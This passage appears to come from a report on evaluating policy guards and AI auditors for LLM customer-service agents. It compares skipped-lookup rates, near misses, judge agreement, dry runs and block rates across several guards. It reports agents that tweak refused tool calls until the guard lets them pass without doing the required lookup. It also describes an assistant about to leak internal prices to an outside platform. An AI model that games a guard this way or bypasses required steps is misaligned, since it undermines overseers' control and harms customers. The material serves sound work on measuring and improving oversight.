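In a near miss, the agent skips a required lookup but the records still end up right, so comparing them with even a correct answer key won't detect the error. Researchers instead list the lookups that each kind of write requires and check whether they appear in the transcript before the write.

The two papers by Kang, Yu and Hwang disagree about what PolicyGuard does to this rate. Both give the share of GPT 5.4's airline writes that lacked a required lookup:

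| | Unguarded | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard paper | 33.8% | 38.5% | 29.1% | – |
| PolicyGuide paper | 25.4% | – | 32.5% | 15.6% |

The PolicyGuard paper counts all writes that ran in conversations on action-required tasks, whether or not the conversation passed. The PolicyGuide paper counts only successful writes in conversations that passed. Each agent had 104 conversations on these tasks, and 45 passed without a guard and 46 with PolicyGuard. Both analyses almost certainly use the same conversations, because the airline scores in the two papers match trial by trial.

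If the two results also rely on the same list of required lookups, both can be true. PolicyGuard would have reduced skipped lookups in the conversations that failed and increased them in those that passed. By the usual definition, only a run that ends correctly can be a near miss, so the PolicyGuide paper measures near misses more strictly. But it compares two different groups of successful conversations, which may have involved different tasks.

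Neither change is large enough to support much of a conclusion. Across the airline tasks, GPT 5.4 completed 146 writes without a guard and 125 with PolicyGuard, and rates from samples of that size often differ by five or seven points through chance alone. The better evidence for PolicyGuard comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kang and colleagues found that the rate over all action-required conversations fell from 14.7 to 4.2 percent. That fall is unlikely to be due to chance, though it doesn't show what happens in successful runs.

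ToolGuard raised the rate for every agent, most sharply for Sonnet, from 14.7 to 35.5 percent. Kang and colleagues suggest that agents altered refused calls until they passed, without doing the missing lookup. Some of these cases may be less worrying because ToolGuard's own code looks up the booking before it allows a change, so the system may have made the check that the agent skipped.

Lookups are only part of a procedure. At the phone company, the measure gave exactly 0 percent for the unguarded agent, PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide. Kang and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure of the measure, which can't tell whether the agent asked if the customer was abroad or confirmed a price. Two of them independently wrote rules for the correct order of diagnosis, consent, repair and final check, then agreed on a combined version. They applied it to 160 conversations per system:

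| Phone company, 160 conversations | Ended correctly | Also followed the procedure | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 79 | 28 | 51 |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 | 67 |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 | 52 |
| Workflow graph in the agent's prompt | 78 | 63 | 15 |

PolicyGuard reached the correct final state nine more times than the unguarded agent but followed the correct procedure seven fewer times. An evaluation of final states alone would have shown only the improvement. PolicyGuide had about as many near misses as the unguarded agent, but far more of its conversations were correct throughout.

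The last row shows that an agent can fail often and still have a high share of successes that follow the procedure. When the agent simply had the workflow graph in its prompt, 81 percent of its successes followed the procedure, the highest share in the table, compared with 63 percent for PolicyGuide. But it succeeded in only about half of its conversations. A more useful figure for a phone company is the number of customers who got a correct repair by the correct procedure, and PolicyGuide leads on that measure. Its developers wrote the procedural rules from the same manual as the workflow graph, which may have favoured PolicyGuide somewhat.

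### Other ways the scores can mislead

A guard will always look good if its own rules define a violation. Sankar and colleagues report zero violations for LeanGuard, and the counts for the compiled airline rules are also zero, but you can't tell from these counts whether a rule is missing. Under the edited airline rules, for example, cancelling a partly flown booking would not count as a violation. A fairer test uses separately written rules, as Yu and colleagues did for NOMOS.

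An AI judge can look for violations outside the guard's rules, but people need to check its verdicts. For LatentRiskBench, two people independently labelled every run, and Cong and colleagues compared the AI auditor's verdicts with those labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.90 between the two people and 0.88 between the people and the auditor. This is good agreement, though the auditor tended to be too strict on short tasks.

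When evaluating a guarded agent, people should check the judge's verdicts on both the guarded and unguarded versions. The LeanGuard judge, for example, wrongly flagged roaming activations, and mistakes like this can make a guard look less effective than it is.

The simulated customer is also a model, and results can depend on which model is used. In their airline experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a different customer model, Qwen3-235B, from the one used for the benchmark's published scores, so they warn against comparing the two sets of scores. JevAct's gains on the phone company tasks disappeared when a different model played the customer. A guard's benefit depends on how hard customers push and how they react to a refusal, so it makes sense to repeat a comparison with at least two customer models.

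Fifty tasks are also too few to detect small effects. PolicyGuard's 12-point gain with GPT 5.4 had an interval of roughly 11 points on either side. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so narrowing the interval to 3 points on either side would take nearly 700 similar tasks. Repeating the same 50 tasks more times removes some of the randomness but can't show how the guard would handle other kinds of requests.

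Finally, the results depend on the model. The PolicyGuard comparisons used GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while LeanGuard's used five small and mid-sized Qwen models. The auditors in LatentRiskBench included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Developers have since released stronger models. JevAct's tests did include Claude Opus 5.5, but they measured task success, not how often the guard's verdicts were right. Newer agents may attempt fewer violations, in which case a guard would prevent fewer of them and its false blocks would matter more. A company changing models can check this by replaying just a few hundred of the new agent's conversations through its existing guard.

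### Testing on live traffic

In a dry run, the guard records its verdicts but blocks nothing. People can then review the calls it would have stopped to measure its precision with real customers, without falsely blocking any customer's call. Bad calls also go through, so a dry run is a poor choice for large refunds unless something else already checks them.

Recall is much harder to estimate this way, because the missed violations are among the calls the guard allowed. In the example of a million calls, the guard allowed 941,000, of which 500 were violations, so a random sample of 1,000 allowed calls would contain about half a violation on average. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on large payments, customers' complaints and calls on which two different guards disagree. These cases can reveal faults in the guard, but they can't give an unbiased estimate of recall because they aren't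 a random sample. The company can also add prepared violations in a test account to see how many the guard catches.

Cong and colleagues audited records of four weeks of work by an unnamed online retailer's marketing assistant, without blocking any of its actions. By ordinary measures, the agent looked fairly safe, with a 92 percent task success rate and harmful outcomes in 8 percent of runs, but its residual risk in the audit was 0.61. In a typical case, the agent was about to send a campaign draft containing internal prices to an outside marketing platform. The researchers confirmed each flag by repeating the action in an isolated copy of the system and using fixed rules to check whether it would break the policy.

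The alarming figure of 0.61 is, by the benchmark's definition, a share of risky runs, not of everything the assistant did. The reported false-positive rate was 2.5 percent, or 1 case in 40. The benchmark's e-commerce set contains exactly 40 benign twins, so this rate may come from prepared examples rather than the retailer's ordinary work. The audit typically added 0.43 seconds per action, and 5 percent of actions took at least 1.9 seconds longer. Checking a million actions at $0.0028 each would cost about $2,800, so reviewing the flags by hand would probably cost more.

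Once the guard is enforcing its verdicts, its block rate is easy to monitor but also easy to misread, because a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agent completes fewer tasks. On the action-required airline tasks, PolicyGuard blocked 95 of GPT 5.4's 233 write calls, or 41 percent, yet the agent reliably completed as many tasks as it did unguarded. Many blocks only required the agent to do a missing step first. In one task with Gemini, Kang and colleagues found nine blocks, some justified and some overly strict, but all four attempts succeeded, compared with three of four without the guard.

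A low block rate isn't necessarily better. A version of PolicyGuard without the checklist blocked only 14 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's write calls, but it let through two of the three write calls on tasks that required a refusal. In deployment, the rate might fall because the agent has improved, because customers have stopped asking for things the guard blocks, or because a fault lets calls bypass the guard. It would be more informative to record whether the agent corrected each blocked call, repeated it, transferred the customer or refused the request. Reviewers should start with the conversations that ended in a refusal, since those customers had the most to lose from a mistake.

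A dry run can't show how refusals affect conversations, because the agent never receives one. After the dry run, the company could enforce the guard in a randomly chosen half of conversations and compare complaints, completed requests and handling time with the other half. Unlike a benchmark comparison, this would include real customers and the company's own mix of requests.

Software can do much of the continuing audit. PROBE, the simulated flight-booking test, uses code to check most of its policies and a model to judge the rest, and a company could divide its audit the same way. Code would check every completed write against the rules on dates, amounts and ownership, and a model would read the conversations to check the other rules. The audit code should be separate from the guard's, because a mistyped limit in shared code would cause the same error in both. People could then review the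 cases where the audit and the guard disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree.
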